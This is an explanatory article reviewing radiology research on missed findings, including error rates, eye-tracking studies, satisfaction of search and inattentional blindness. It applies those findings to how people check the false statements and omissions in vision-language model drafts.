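# What radiology's research on missed findings teaches about human checking of multimodal AI outputs

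## What is a perceptual miss, and what does it mean to check a multimodal AI output?

Radiologists read medical images for signs of disease, and they regularly fail to report abnormalities that are plainly visible when someone looks back at the same image. Such a failure is called a perceptual miss. Researchers have measured these misses since the 1940s, first on chest X-rays for tuberculosis and later on almost every kind of scan. Their work is now relevant to checking the output of vision-language models. These AI models take images and text as input and produce text, such as a description of a photograph, an answer to a question about it or a draft radiology report. The output can be wrong, so a person, called the checker, often has to compare it with the image and approve, correct or reject it.

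Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small nodule, a rounded spot that may be an early cancer, in the upper part of the right lung. A vision-language model drafts a report that leaves out the nodule and describes a little fluid at the base of the left lung, which the image does not show. The rest of the draft is correct, so the checker has to find two errors. The fluid is a false statement, a claim in an AI output that the image does not support. Many writers call this a hallucination. The missing nodule is an omission, something important in the image that the output leaves out.

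### False statements and omissions

The checker can test the sentence about fluid by looking at the base of the left lung, because the sentence states both the finding and its location. The draft doesn't mention the nodule, so to find it the checker has to search the whole image for any abnormality, as a radiologist would without a draft. A checker who only verifies what the draft says could confirm every sentence and still approve a report that omits a cancer.

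Classifications of report errors do not always separate missed findings from false ones. For *RadCoT*, a framework for detecting errors in radiology reports, three radiologists sorted errors into five categories. One of these, "omission/insertion", included both findings that the report failed to mention and findings that were not there. This combined category may be good enough for describing a faulty report, but it would be a poor measure of checking, because a high catch rate could come entirely from the insertions.

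A named target also affects what people see once they look. In *How To Minimize Perceptual Error and Maximize Expertise in Medical Imaging*, Kundel (2007) describes how he and a colleague asked laypeople and radiologists to draw what they saw in a puzzle picture and some medical images. Once viewers knew that the puzzle picture showed a cow's head, they organised the same blotches differently and drew a cow. A radiologist who was shown an ultrasound image of a pancreatic cancer drew a lower edge to the tumour where the image has no edge. So a specific claim shortens the search, but it may also supply part of what the checker sees. Radiology's nearest equivalent is the clinical history that comes with an image. Kundel cites studies in which the history helped readers, studies in which it made no difference and one in which it made them worse. He thinks the choice of cases and readers strongly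 biased the individual studies.

### Perceptual and cognitive errors

*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides the interpretation of an image into four steps: detection (noticing something that merits a closer look), recognition (deciding that it is pathological), discrimination (working out what type it is) and diagnosis. If detection fails, the other steps never happen, however much the radiologist knows.

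Reading errors are therefore usually divided into perceptual errors, in which the radiologist fails to identify a visible abnormality, and cognitive errors, in which the radiologist identifies it but gets its meaning wrong. In the example, a checker who never notices the nodule has made a perceptual error, while one who notices it but takes it for a blood vessel has made a cognitive error. Some missed diagnoses are neither, because an image's resolution or contrast can be too poor to show the disease, as Bruno, Walker and Abujudeh (2015) point out in *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes*.

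Perceptual errors are the majority in most counts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts them at 60–80% of all errors, with cognitive errors making up the rest. *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Farooq and colleagues, 2020) gives a wider range of 42–80%. In one series of 254 brain and spine imaging errors, *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) classed 190 (74.8%) as perceptual.

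Much of the spread seems to come from definitions. Eye-tracking can separate three kinds of miss (never looking at the target, looking too briefly to register it, and looking at length but dismissing it). Hospitals do not track their radiologists' eyes, so in practice all three count as perceptual. Samei and Krupinski (2010), in *Medical image perception*, put the third kind with the cognitive errors, and their split is 55% visual to 45% cognitive. The 42% at the bottom of the wider range probably has a different origin. Kim and Mansfield, whose 2014 classification Brady reproduces, classed 42% of 1,269 errors as "under-reading", meaning that the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality. They had separate headings for misses with an apparent cause, such as a first finding that ended the search or an abnormality at the edge of the scan. Waite and colleagues' 2019 review adds these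 up to another 42%. On that reading, missed findings make up 84% of the series, and the low figure counts only the misses with no apparent cause.

Experience does not clearly protect against perceptual errors. Patel and colleagues found that when neuroradiologists with five years' experience or less made an error, the odds that they had misinterpreted a finding rather than overlooked it were about twice those of their more experienced colleagues. Senior radiologists' errors were thus relatively more likely to be perceptual. Perceptual errors also occurred on faster shifts, at about 6.0 cases an hour compared with 5.0 for errors of interpretation. Both results compare types of error, and the study had no matched set of correctly read cases, so it could not show whether senior or hurried radiologists miss more overall.

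### A third of films, or one in twenty-five

The modern study of radiologists' errors began by accident. After the Second World War, the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which X-ray technique worked best for mass tuberculosis screening. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes the test. Technicians X-rayed everyone at one veterans' institution with four techniques, and five expert readers independently interpreted every set of films, reading the standard large films twice. On the standard films, one reader called 50 of 1,256 people positive and another called 100. Yerushalmy then treated one reader's 59 positives on the standard films as the true cases. The same reader missed between 24% and 30% of them on the other three techniques, but had also missed, on first reading the standard films, 22% of the cases they called positive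 on the second reading. Results varied far more between readers, and between one reader's two readings, than between techniques.

The radiologist Henry Garland followed this up in *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949). According to Lysen's history of the episode, *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (2023), the two reports together showed that readers disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. Later reviewers usually state Garland's result as an error rate. In their 2020 review, Waite and colleagues say that radiologists misread 33% of positive films (those containing an abnormality), measured against an expert consensus. They put the error rate in ordinary clinical practice at about 4%.

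Garland's third is a share of the abnormal films only, while the 4% is a share of all studies, including normal ones with no abnormality to miss. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 1,000 films, of which 100 are abnormal, misses 30 of the abnormal ones and raises a false alarm on 5 of the rest. The radiologist has missed 30% of the abnormal films but made an error on only 3.5% of all films. *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes* (Shore, 2007), summarising an article by the radiologist Leonard Berlin, reports that the error rate falls from an average of 30% to 3.5–4% when the sample mixes normal and abnormal cases as a clinic would.

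The smaller figure measures how many of the reports leaving a hospital are wrong, but the larger one matters more for checking, because a checker is there to catch errors. A checker who judges 96% of drafts correctly may still approve a third of the faulty ones.

The error rate depends on what counts as an error as well as on the denominator. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with something in 14.5% of 993 overnight reports by trainees, but only 5.6% of the reports had a discrepancy that would alter the patient's treatment. A rate measured in everyday practice also includes only the errors that somebody later discovers. Patel and colleagues' 254 errors came from roughly 75,000 examinations, a rate under 0.5%. They thought this low rate reflected how their department discovered errors and which ones it considered significant, and said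 explicitly that it was not evidence that their colleagues were unusually accurate.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A single error rate combines mistakes with quite different consequences. Swets (2000) separates them using the example of a radiologist who must say whether a patient has cancer. The disease is present or absent and the radiologist says yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives counts from Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, for two imaginary tests on the same 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. Its third column translates the outcomes for a checker, who is looking for an error in the draft.

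| Outcome | Reading for disease | Checking a draft | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Disease present, reader reports it | Error present, checker flags it | 140 | 80 |
| Miss | Disease present, reader passes the case | Error present, checker passes the draft | 60 | 120 |
| False alarm | Disease absent, reader reports it | No error, checker flags one | 100 | 40 |
| Correct pass | Disease absent, reader passes the case | No error, checker passes the draft | 900 | 960 |

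Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target that the reader flags: 140 of 200, or 70%, for Test A, and 80 of 200, or 40%, for Test B. Specificity is the share of cases without the target that the reader does not flag, here 90% for A and 96% for B. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 87% for both, although Test B misses twice as many sick patients. Accuracy also depends on prevalence, the share of cases that contain the target. If 60% of the patients had the disease, Test A's accuracy would fall to 78% even though its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. If only 5% had it, Metz notes, a physician could be right 95% of the time by calling every patient healthy without looking at the evidence.

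An AI draft has a definite number of statements, each true or false, so we can calculate sensitivity and specificity for false statements by counting individual statements. Omissions need a different unit, because nobody can count the things a draft correctly did not mention. The sensible unit is the whole draft, which either leaves out something important or does not.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the decision criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before saying that a target is present. Metz pictures the evidence as a scale on which healthy and diseased cases overlap, and the reader draws a line somewhere along it. A stricter line produces fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hits against false alarms for every position of the line. The area under the curve measures how well the reader can tell the two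 groups apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Two large screening studies that Kundel reviews show why the distinction matters. In a study of 31,293 male smokers, readers of chest films missed about half of the lung cancers and gave a false alarm in about 2% of cases. In a study of 49,528 women, readers of mammograms missed an average of 60% of the breast cancers, also with about 2% false alarms. Despite these similar error rates, the area under the curve was 0.94 for the chest films and 0.74 for the mammograms. The chest readers could separate sick from healthy rather well but used a strict criterion, so a more lenient one would have caught many more cancers with a modest increase in false alarms. A more lenient criterion would have helped the mammogram readers less. A checker who misses errors may likewise be failing to see them or may be reluctant to object, and a supervisor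 cannot tell which from the miss rate alone.

### Judging a miss in retrospect

An abnormality counts as a perceptual miss only if someone looks back at the image and decides that it was visible. Sometimes surgery or an autopsy shows what the patient had. More often the standard is the opinion of other radiologists, which is less certain. Yerushalmy called the problem "a vicious circle" because only the films could show who was positive, so he counted as positive the 61 people whom at least three of the five readers had picked out on the standard film. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* distinguishes a discrepancy, which is a disagreement between two readings, from an error, which requires a reference standard that shows one of them to be wrong. Brady cites a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the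 original reports. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

Reviewers judge a missed finding more harshly when they know the outcome. This is an effect of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe falsely, after learning how something turned out, that one would have predicted it. The clearest measurement in Brady's review comes from a 1993 study that re-examined earlier mammograms of women newly diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers identified signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they read the mammograms blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. On that evidence, a second uninformed reader would also have failed to report close to half of the cancers that an informed reviewer considers visible and missed. Patel and colleagues' adjudicators had the later medical records, so some of the study's 190 perceptual errors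 may also be findings that a second uninformed reader would not have reported.

Kundel's cow suggests why. After the prompt, a viewer organises the picture around the answer and finds it hard to believe they missed it earlier. Berlin, whom Brady quotes, made much the same complaint about malpractice trials, where jurors can see the tumour as soon as a lawyer points to it.

Hindsight should distort judgements of omissions more than judgements of false statements. The checker in the opening example had already read the sentence about fluid, so a reviewer who later looks at the base of the left lung is doing nearly the same task. But the reviewer knows where the nodule is, while the checker did not know it existed. A fairer test would give the same image and draft to several other checkers, without hinting that anything is missing, and count how many find the nodule.

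## What did eye-tracking show about visible findings that were missed?

Someone who misses a nodule may never have looked at that part of the lung, or may have looked straight at the nodule and moved on. Counting misses doesn't show which happened, and asking people afterwards doesn't settle it, because they remember poorly where they have looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which volunteers viewed an everyday scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. Their clicks were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else might have looked. Radiologists in several early studies likewise reported an adequate scan of a chest film when they had not looked directly at large parts of the lungs, according to *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*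 (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981).

### What an eye-tracker records

A modern eye-tracker films the eye while shining invisible infrared light at it. The light makes a small reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Software calculates where the person is looking by comparing the position of this reflection with the centre of the pupil (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*).

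When people look at an image, their eyes pause on one spot, often for a quarter to a third of a second, and then jump to the next. Researchers call each pause a fixation and usually ignore pauses shorter than about a tenth of a second. Dwell time is the total time the eyes rest on one region, which can include several fixations.

An eye tracker records only the point of gaze, so researchers have to decide how close that point must come to an abnormality for it to count as looked at. They measure this distance as an angle at the eye, and one degree covers about 1.1 cm on a film 63 cm away. Vision gets worse gradually away from the centre of gaze, so there is no natural cutoff. Wu and Wolfe cite one study that put the most effective field for finding nodules at 3.5 degrees around the centre of gaze, and another in which detection fell by half at 5 degrees. A researcher who draws a wider circle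 around each nodule will therefore count fewer nodules as never looked at.

### The 1978 study of missed lung nodules

Radiology's three kinds of miss come from a 1978 study by Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody. They recorded the eye movements of radiologists searching chest X-ray films for lung nodules, then examined the recording around each nodule that a radiologist had failed to report.

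Brunyé and colleagues describe how the misses were sorted. A miss was a search error if the radiologist's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about 3 cm at the distance above). It was a recognition error if the gaze came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds. In that case, the radiologist had looked in the right place, but the nodule had not stood out from the ribs and blood vessels around it. It was a decision error if the gaze stayed longer, because the researchers inferred that the radiologist had noticed something, considered it and wrongly dismissed it.

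About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. So the radiologists had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they failed to report. Search and recognition errors together make up 55%, which is probably where Samei and Krupinski's split between visual and cognitive errors comes from.

Reviews disagree on the time limit. Brunyé and colleagues give 600 milliseconds, while Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives "less than about half a second". The original investigators' 1981 summary of the study mentions a field of 3 degrees and the division into 30% and 70%, but no time limit. The 600 milliseconds comes with an equally exact angle, so it is more likely to be the original value and Wolfe's figure a rounding. The choice of limit changes how misses are divided between recognition and decision errors,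 but not the 30% classed as search errors.

### Can one time limit separate recognition from decision?

The time limit is based on the assumption that a long look means the reader was deliberating and a short look means nothing registered. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) object in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single limit will misclassify some misses.

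An experiment by Carmody and colleagues supports the objection. They showed chest images to three experienced readers, one of them a radiologist, for between 60 and 480 milliseconds. A cross first marked where to look, and the reader then judged whether that spot contained a nodule. Accuracy on nodules stopped improving after 180 milliseconds. With the longest exposure, readers recognised all the most visible nodules but only 53% of the least visible ones. A radiologist whose eyes rest on a nodule for 400 milliseconds may therefore have had all the time that would help, yet the look would be too short under the 1978 rule. The comparison is imperfect because a radiologist searching freely has no cross to mark the spot.

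Carmody and colleagues thought the readers needed to compare the suspicious spot with normal anatomy elsewhere on the film, which the brief exposures prevented. To test this, they let four radiologists search ten of the images freely, six times each. The researchers looked for comparison scans, in which the eyes rest on the nodule, jump at least 5 degrees away and then return. Radiologists made these scans for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence and 86% of those they looked at but did not report.

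That pattern suggests the radiologists had noticed most of the unreported nodules but decided not to report them. However, the experiment used only six different nodules, and each radiologist saw them repeatedly. The researchers also compared the 86% with a baseline of 1.7% on normal images. This exaggerates the contrast, because the 86% is a share of nodules and the 1.7% is a share of eye movements.

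In another experiment, the group divided chest films into six parts and showed each part separately, expecting fuller coverage to reduce search errors. Radiologists found no more nodules than on whole films and raised 37% more false alarms. The need for comparison may explain why the method did not help.

Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which Berbaum's group tried to separate recognition errors from decision errors by asking radiologists to talk through their search of chest films. The researchers could then tell whether the radiologists were consciously considering an abnormality. This method classified more misses as recognition errors and fewer as decision errors than a time limit had, whereas the comparison scans point towards decision errors. But radiologists missed fewer second abnormalities when they talked, so the method changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

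In *Detection or decision errors?*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004) tracked the gaze of four experienced radiologists reading 45 chest images, which included 33 nodules. For each type of answer, they plotted the share of places the radiologists were still looking at as time passed, up to 15 seconds. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, about half as long as they spent on the nodules they found. They looked for more than one second in 65% of the misses, but when they correctly judged an area to be normal, they did so within one second 80% of the time.

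Manning and colleagues concluded that most of the misses were failures of decision. They based this on a conventional limit of about one second, so the objection to time limits applies to their conclusion too. Across the seven radiologists in the wider study, the missed nodules were not measurably smaller, fainter or more blurred than the ones the radiologists found, so those differences don't explain the misses. The team suggested telling radiologists that the longer they deliberate before calling something normal, the more likely they are to be wrong.

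Both studies used lung nodules on chest X-rays, but the 1978 study classed 30% of misses as search errors and Manning's classed none that way. The proportions evidently depend on the readers, the images and what counts as looking at a nodule, so the 1978 split of 30, 25 and 45% is not a constant. In both studies, radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed, but it is much less certain how many of those they consciously rejected.

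### What experts see in the first glance

Expert radiologists learn much about an image before they have time to search it. In an experiment that Kundel recounts, ten radiologists saw chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too short a time to shift their gaze. The X-rays showed conditions ranging from pneumonia and a collapsed lung to a single nodule. The radiologists identified 70% of the abnormalities, compared with 97% when they had unlimited time.

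A glance is less reliable for subtle findings. Kundel also reports a study by Oestmann and colleagues, who showed radiologists images of lung cancers for 250 milliseconds. The radiologists detected 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%, respectively. All these figures are hit rates, and without the matching false-alarm rates we can't tell how much of the success came from a readiness to say yes.

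Kundel and his colleagues recorded the first few fixations of mammographers and trainees. The mammographers' eyes went straight to the cancer on about half of the images, while most trainees' eyes did so on only 20%. Kundel concludes that experts first take in the image as a whole and that this overall impression guides their search. Wu and Wolfe point out that ordinary attention could provide some of this guidance, because a small, round, white spot can attract attention in any search, and attention can shift before the eyes move.

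Experts can also sense that something is wrong without knowing where it is. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists saw mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. They distinguished normal from abnormal cases better than chance, but did no better than chance when asked to mark the most suspicious place on a blank outline of the breast. In a later experiment, radiologists did better than chance even on images of the patient's other breast, which contained no visible cancer, so the texture of the tissue apparently carried some information.

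A quick look may therefore help an expert decide which images deserve more attention, but it is a poor way to verify a particular claim. Similarly, someone checking an image description might have a fair sense that it suits the photograph without knowing whether one detail is right. Kundel advises radiologists to look at an image and reach a conclusion before reading the clinical history, then look again and revise the conclusion if necessary. Checkers could likewise reach their own conclusion about an image before reading the AI draft, then look again. Kundel does not cite a trial of this advice, though.

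### Searching through a CT scan

The studies so far used flat images. A CT scan produces a stack of cross-sections, or slices, that the radiologist scrolls through, so researchers have to record which slice is on the screen as well as where the radiologist is looking. Scrolling makes some decisions easier. For example, a radiologist can often tell a nodule from a blood vessel because the nodule appears and disappears within a few slices, while the vessel continues through many.

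Wolfe and his colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 radiologists searching CT scans for lung nodules, and found two main ways of searching. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the image while they scrolled quickly through the whole stack of slices, then did the same for another part. "Scanners" looked all over a slice before moving slowly to the next, and might go through the stack only once. The researchers did not have enough data to say which method was better. The division may not hold for other types of scan. Radiologists reading breast tomosynthesis, which produces a similar stack of X-ray slices, scrolled quickly like drillers but moved their eyes widely like scanners.

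Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, used eye-tracking to measure how much of the lung 13 radiologists searched for nodules. The researchers added artificial 5 mm nodules at random positions in 40 lung scans. Lung tissue counted as searched if it lay within about 3 cm of any point where the radiologist looked. The radiologists spent an average of 3 minutes and 16 seconds on each scan and searched only 26.7% of the lung.

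The radiologists searched about a quarter of the lung, but the areas they searched contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, depending on the radiologist. An unguided search of the same size would have passed near roughly 42. The radiologists probably noticed something at the edge of their vision and then looked towards it. Wu and Wolfe use this study to illustrate how experts learn which places they can ignore, but that explanation seems incomplete because Rubin's team had placed the nodules at random.

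Radiologists often missed nodules even when they looked near them. One reported only 47 of the 100 nodules within the area they had searched, and another reported 103 of 124. Overall, each radiologist found between 30% and 73% of the nodules. Those who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, but the relationship was only moderate. Since a 3 cm margin is generous, some of the missed nodules may have been well away from the centre of gaze. But Rubin told AuntMinnie, for *Gaze tracking uncovers nodule detection patterns*, that radiologists varied remarkably in how often they missed nodules at the very centre of their gaze.

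The mix of errors also seems to change in CT. In a 2011 conference abstract, Drew, Vo and colleagues reported that radiologists had never looked at many of the nodules they missed in CT stacks. Decision errors were uncommon, though the researchers acknowledged that their artificial nodules may simply have been easy to identify. They suggested that radiologists who pause on a slice may overestimate how thoroughly they have searched it.

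The review *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes different mixtures of errors for other scans. In virtual colonoscopy, where the reader travels through a computer model of the bowel, there were almost no search errors, and most misses were recognition errors. The moving view probably brings nearly everything past the centre of the screen. In breast tomosynthesis, misses of tiny calcium deposits were evenly divided between search and recognition errors, but misses of larger masses were mostly recognition errors. A layout that brings the target in front of the eyes can evidently prevent search errors, but the reader may still fail to recognise the target.

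### What can a record of looking prove?

Suppose a log shows that a checker kept an image open for 40 seconds before approving the AI output. The log rules out only that the checker approved the output without opening the image. Any of the three kinds of miss could still have happened. Eye-tracking would be stronger evidence, because it could show that the checker never looked at the relevant place. But a checker who did look there may still have missed the error, as Manning's radiologists missed nodules they had looked at for an average of three seconds.

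An AI description of a kitchen counter photograph might include the sentence "A closed bottle of bleach stands beside the kettle" when the bottle is open and its cap lies on the counter. The word "closed" makes the sentence false, and a checker could approve it after any of the three kinds of miss.

In a search error, the checker looks at the kettle, glances around the kitchen and returns to the text without looking at the top of the bottle. They may notice a bottle at the edge of their vision and accept the rest of the sentence. The classification again depends on where the researcher draws the circle. If it surrounds the whole bottle, a look at the label would count as a look at the target, and the same miss would be classed as a recognition error.

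In a recognition error, the checker looks at the top of the bottle, perhaps for a fifth of a second, but doesn't register that the cap is missing. The checker confirms that there is a bottle of bleach beside the kettle, which is most of the sentence's content, and moves on.

A checker making a decision error would appear to be working carefully. They look at the top of the bottle, then at the cap on the counter, then back at the bottle, for several seconds in all. They wonder whether the bottle is open but decide that the cap belongs to something else. A supervisor who judged diligence by viewing time would rate this checker highest of the three, even though they let the error through.

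The sentence being checked would probably affect which kind of miss occurs. Kundel, Nodine and Toto (1999), in *Eye-position study of the effects of a verbal prompt and pictorial backgrounds*, found that prompting readers to look for nodules made them look early at the places where nodules were most likely, and made them less strict about what counted as a nodule. They reported more real nodules and more false ones, but were no better at telling the two apart. A sentence that mentions a bottle beside the kettle should likewise lead the checker to look at the bottle, making search errors less common. If it also makes the checker less strict, they may accept weak evidence that the bottle is closed. This is an inference from a different task, since Kundel's readers were searching for nodules and had no written claim to verify.

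An omission, such as a lit gas ring that the description failed to mention, would give the checker no such guidance on where to look. Search errors would therefore probably account for a larger share of missed omissions than of missed false statements.

After the checker has approved the sentence about the bottle and closed the photograph, a supervisor could learn more by asking where the cap was than by studying the viewing record. The answer "on the bottle" would reveal that the checker had missed the error, while "on the counter" would suggest that the checker had seen the cap and approved the sentence anyway.

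## Why are second and unexpected findings missed?

In the opening example, a checker who deletes the false sentence about fluid still has to find the omitted nodule. Radiologists have suspected since the 1960s that finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss another, an effect called satisfaction of search. Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that it accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. Radiologists also miss large abnormalities of a kind they were not looking for.

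### The same abnormality with and without another one

A patient with two abnormalities may simply have an image that is harder to read, so everyday cases can't show whether the first finding caused the second miss. Kevin Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa avoided this problem in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They took images that already contained an abnormality and added an artificial nodule elsewhere. Readers interpreted the images with and without the nodule. The original abnormality was identical in both versions, so any difference in how often readers detected it had to come from the nodule. Readers detected the original abnormality less well when the nodule was there.

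In the group's early studies, which used X-ray film, the added nodule reduced hits but left false alarms unchanged. Berbaum's group later repeated the experiment with 64 computed chest X-rays and 20 radiologists in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015). According to Adamo and colleagues, studies of computed X-rays have mostly found that both hits and false alarms fall, meaning readers become less willing to report anything further. Nobody knows why the pattern changed. If the later pattern applies to checking AI outputs, someone who has corrected one sentence may see a second error but want stronger evidence before objecting again.

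Psychologists have found the same effect in students searching for the letter T among L-shaped distractors, so it is not unique to radiology. Some of these studies exaggerated the effect because they measured how often people found a faint target after an obvious one, but left out trials in which people found the faint target first. The faint target tended to be easiest to find in those trials. Correcting the calculation made the effect smaller but did not remove it.

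### Do readers stop looking?

The term "satisfaction of search" implies that radiologists miss findings because they find something, feel satisfied and stop searching too soon. Berbaum's group tested this with ten readers in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991). The readers missed more of the original abnormalities when a nodule had been added to the image, but they spent about as long on the image as they did without the nodule.

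In a more direct test, *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998) tracked the gaze of 20 radiologists reading ten chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. When the radiologists missed an original abnormality, they had looked at the area around it for an average of 7.8 seconds with the nodule present and 7.45 seconds without it. The nodule evidently did not make them neglect that area.

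Samuel (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, tracked the gaze of eight radiologists and found the effect in the opposite direction. The original abnormalities made the radiologists worse at finding the added nodules, but the nodules did not make them worse at finding the original abnormalities. Samuel concluded that obvious abnormalities draw attention away from subtle ones. The radiologists looked at about 90% of the targets they missed, so they rarely stopped before reaching them. However, they gave a missed nodule a prolonged look only when the image contained no other abnormality. In this study, a first finding seems to have shortened the time radiologists spent looking at a second, whereas Berbaum and colleagues found no such change.

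Samuel's radiologists also spent less time searching images with two abnormalities, as the early explanation predicts. But they had only 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so the result is hard to interpret.

Total reading time can hide early stopping, because it includes the time a reader spends examining the first finding. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a CT study by Berbaum's group in which total time stayed about the same when a nodule was added. Radiologists spent 9 seconds longer on the slices containing the nodule but 12 seconds less on the others.

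Hollingworth and colleagues then ran an experiment that measured search time separately. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked people to find them all. Each scene contained zero, one or two faces, some obvious and some faint. Sixty people with no radiology training found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48% when the scene also contained an obvious face. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% and 50%, respectively.

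When a scene contained only a faint face and the untrained participants missed it, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds. When they found an obvious face but missed the faint one, they had searched for 12.8 seconds, excluding the time they took to report the obvious face. People who searched for less time after a first find also tended to show a larger satisfaction-of-search effect, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

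This is good evidence that people can stop early, but the experiment's design gave them a reason to. An obvious face appeared in 36 of the 60 scenes, and 12 of those also contained a faint one. Of the other 24 scenes, 12 contained a faint face. The chance of a faint face was therefore one in three when there was an obvious face and one in two when there wasn't. Participants also knew that no scene had more than two faces. Hollingworth and colleagues list the low share of two-face scenes among the possible reasons for their result. Adamo and colleagues describe a similar effect in another experiment, where people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first.

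Early stopping therefore seems to cause some misses of second findings, but it can't be the main cause on chest X-rays, because radiologists usually look at the abnormality they miss. It may matter more when there is a lot to search. In the displays of Ts and Ls, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed.

### Similar targets and used-up attention

Another explanation is that finding one target sets the reader to look for more of the same kind, which researchers call a perceptual set. The best evidence that Adamo and colleagues review comes from a simulated baggage-screening task with nearly 100 possible targets. People missed fewer second targets when these shared the first target's colour or belonged to the same category, as a gun and bullets do, and the improvement was largest when the two targets were identical. But finding the first target still made people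 miss some identical ones, so a perceptual set can't be the whole explanation.

People may also miss a second target because they are still processing the first, or holding its position in mind, and have less attention and memory capacity left. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen as soon as they had found it. In another, they were especially likely to miss a second target if their eyes landed on it 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after landing on the first. Clutter around a target also interfered more when that target was the second one. Limited capacity could explain why some radiologists looked at an abnormality without recognising it. Adamo and colleagues consider the evidence for this explanation strong, but say that nobody has specified how the first target uses up the capacity.

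The three explanations are compatible, and all of them could apply to the same checker. After deleting the false sentence about fluid, the checker might approve the rest of the draft early, look only for more fluid, or pass over the nodule while still thinking about how to reword the report.

### Findings that nobody asked about

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while focused on another task. In the best-known demonstration, people counted the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players.

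In 2013, Trafton Drew and his colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it. More than half of those 20 had looked directly at it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024). All 25 people in a comparison group without medical training also missed it.

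Radiologists do not look for gorillas in their work, so the gorilla experiment did not show whether they would also miss an unexpected disease. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm in a series of chest CT scans. The last scan also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. The mass was visible on 17 of the scan's 66 slices and was about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. After this scan, the researchers asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything else, then asked about each finding by name.

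Of the 50 radiologists, 33 (66%) reported no sign of breast cancer and 15 (30%) reported no sign of enlarged lymph nodes. Fewer than 17 may have noticed the mass unprompted, because two of the 17 who said yes when asked about breast cancer had just said they noticed no other medically relevant finding. The researchers suggest that the radiologists missed the mass more often than the lymph nodes because it lay outside the chest wall, away from where they were searching for nodules. Those who missed the mass had looked at it for an average of half a second, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it, although the researchers considered the evidence for this difference inconclusive.

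Experience did not predict who missed the mass. The radiologists who missed it had an average of 12.1 years' experience, and those who reported it had 12.8. Those who missed it also did about as well at the main task, finding 58% of the nodules compared with 60% for those who reported it.

Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan online to 30 other radiologists and gave them the broader task of ticking which abnormalities were present. Only one (3%) missed the breast mass and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. This shows that the mass was easy to see, but the two groups' tasks differed in more than breadth. The first group had to locate 11 nodules one by one, while the second only had to tick boxes on a list that included "a breast mass" and "lymphadenopathy" (enlarged lymph nodes). Because the list named both abnormalities, we can't tell from this result how many radiologists would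 find them if asked simply to report anything abnormal.

Naming possible findings may prompt false positives too. Fourteen of the 30 radiologists also ticked pneumonia, which the researchers had not listed among the abnormalities in that scan. But nobody ticked a breast mass or enlarged lymph nodes on a normal scan.

Hults and colleagues doubt that the breast-mass experiment is a clean test of inattentional blindness. Radiologists know that they should watch for other diseases, so they may have given them some attention, and a radiologist who noticed one of the two findings might then have looked for more. Whether a miss is due to inattentional blindness makes no difference to the patient, but it could affect the remedy. Scores on tests of attention and memory help predict who will miss a target they know about, but hardly predict who will miss a truly unexpected one. Choosing checkers with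 better attention might therefore reduce only misses of known targets.

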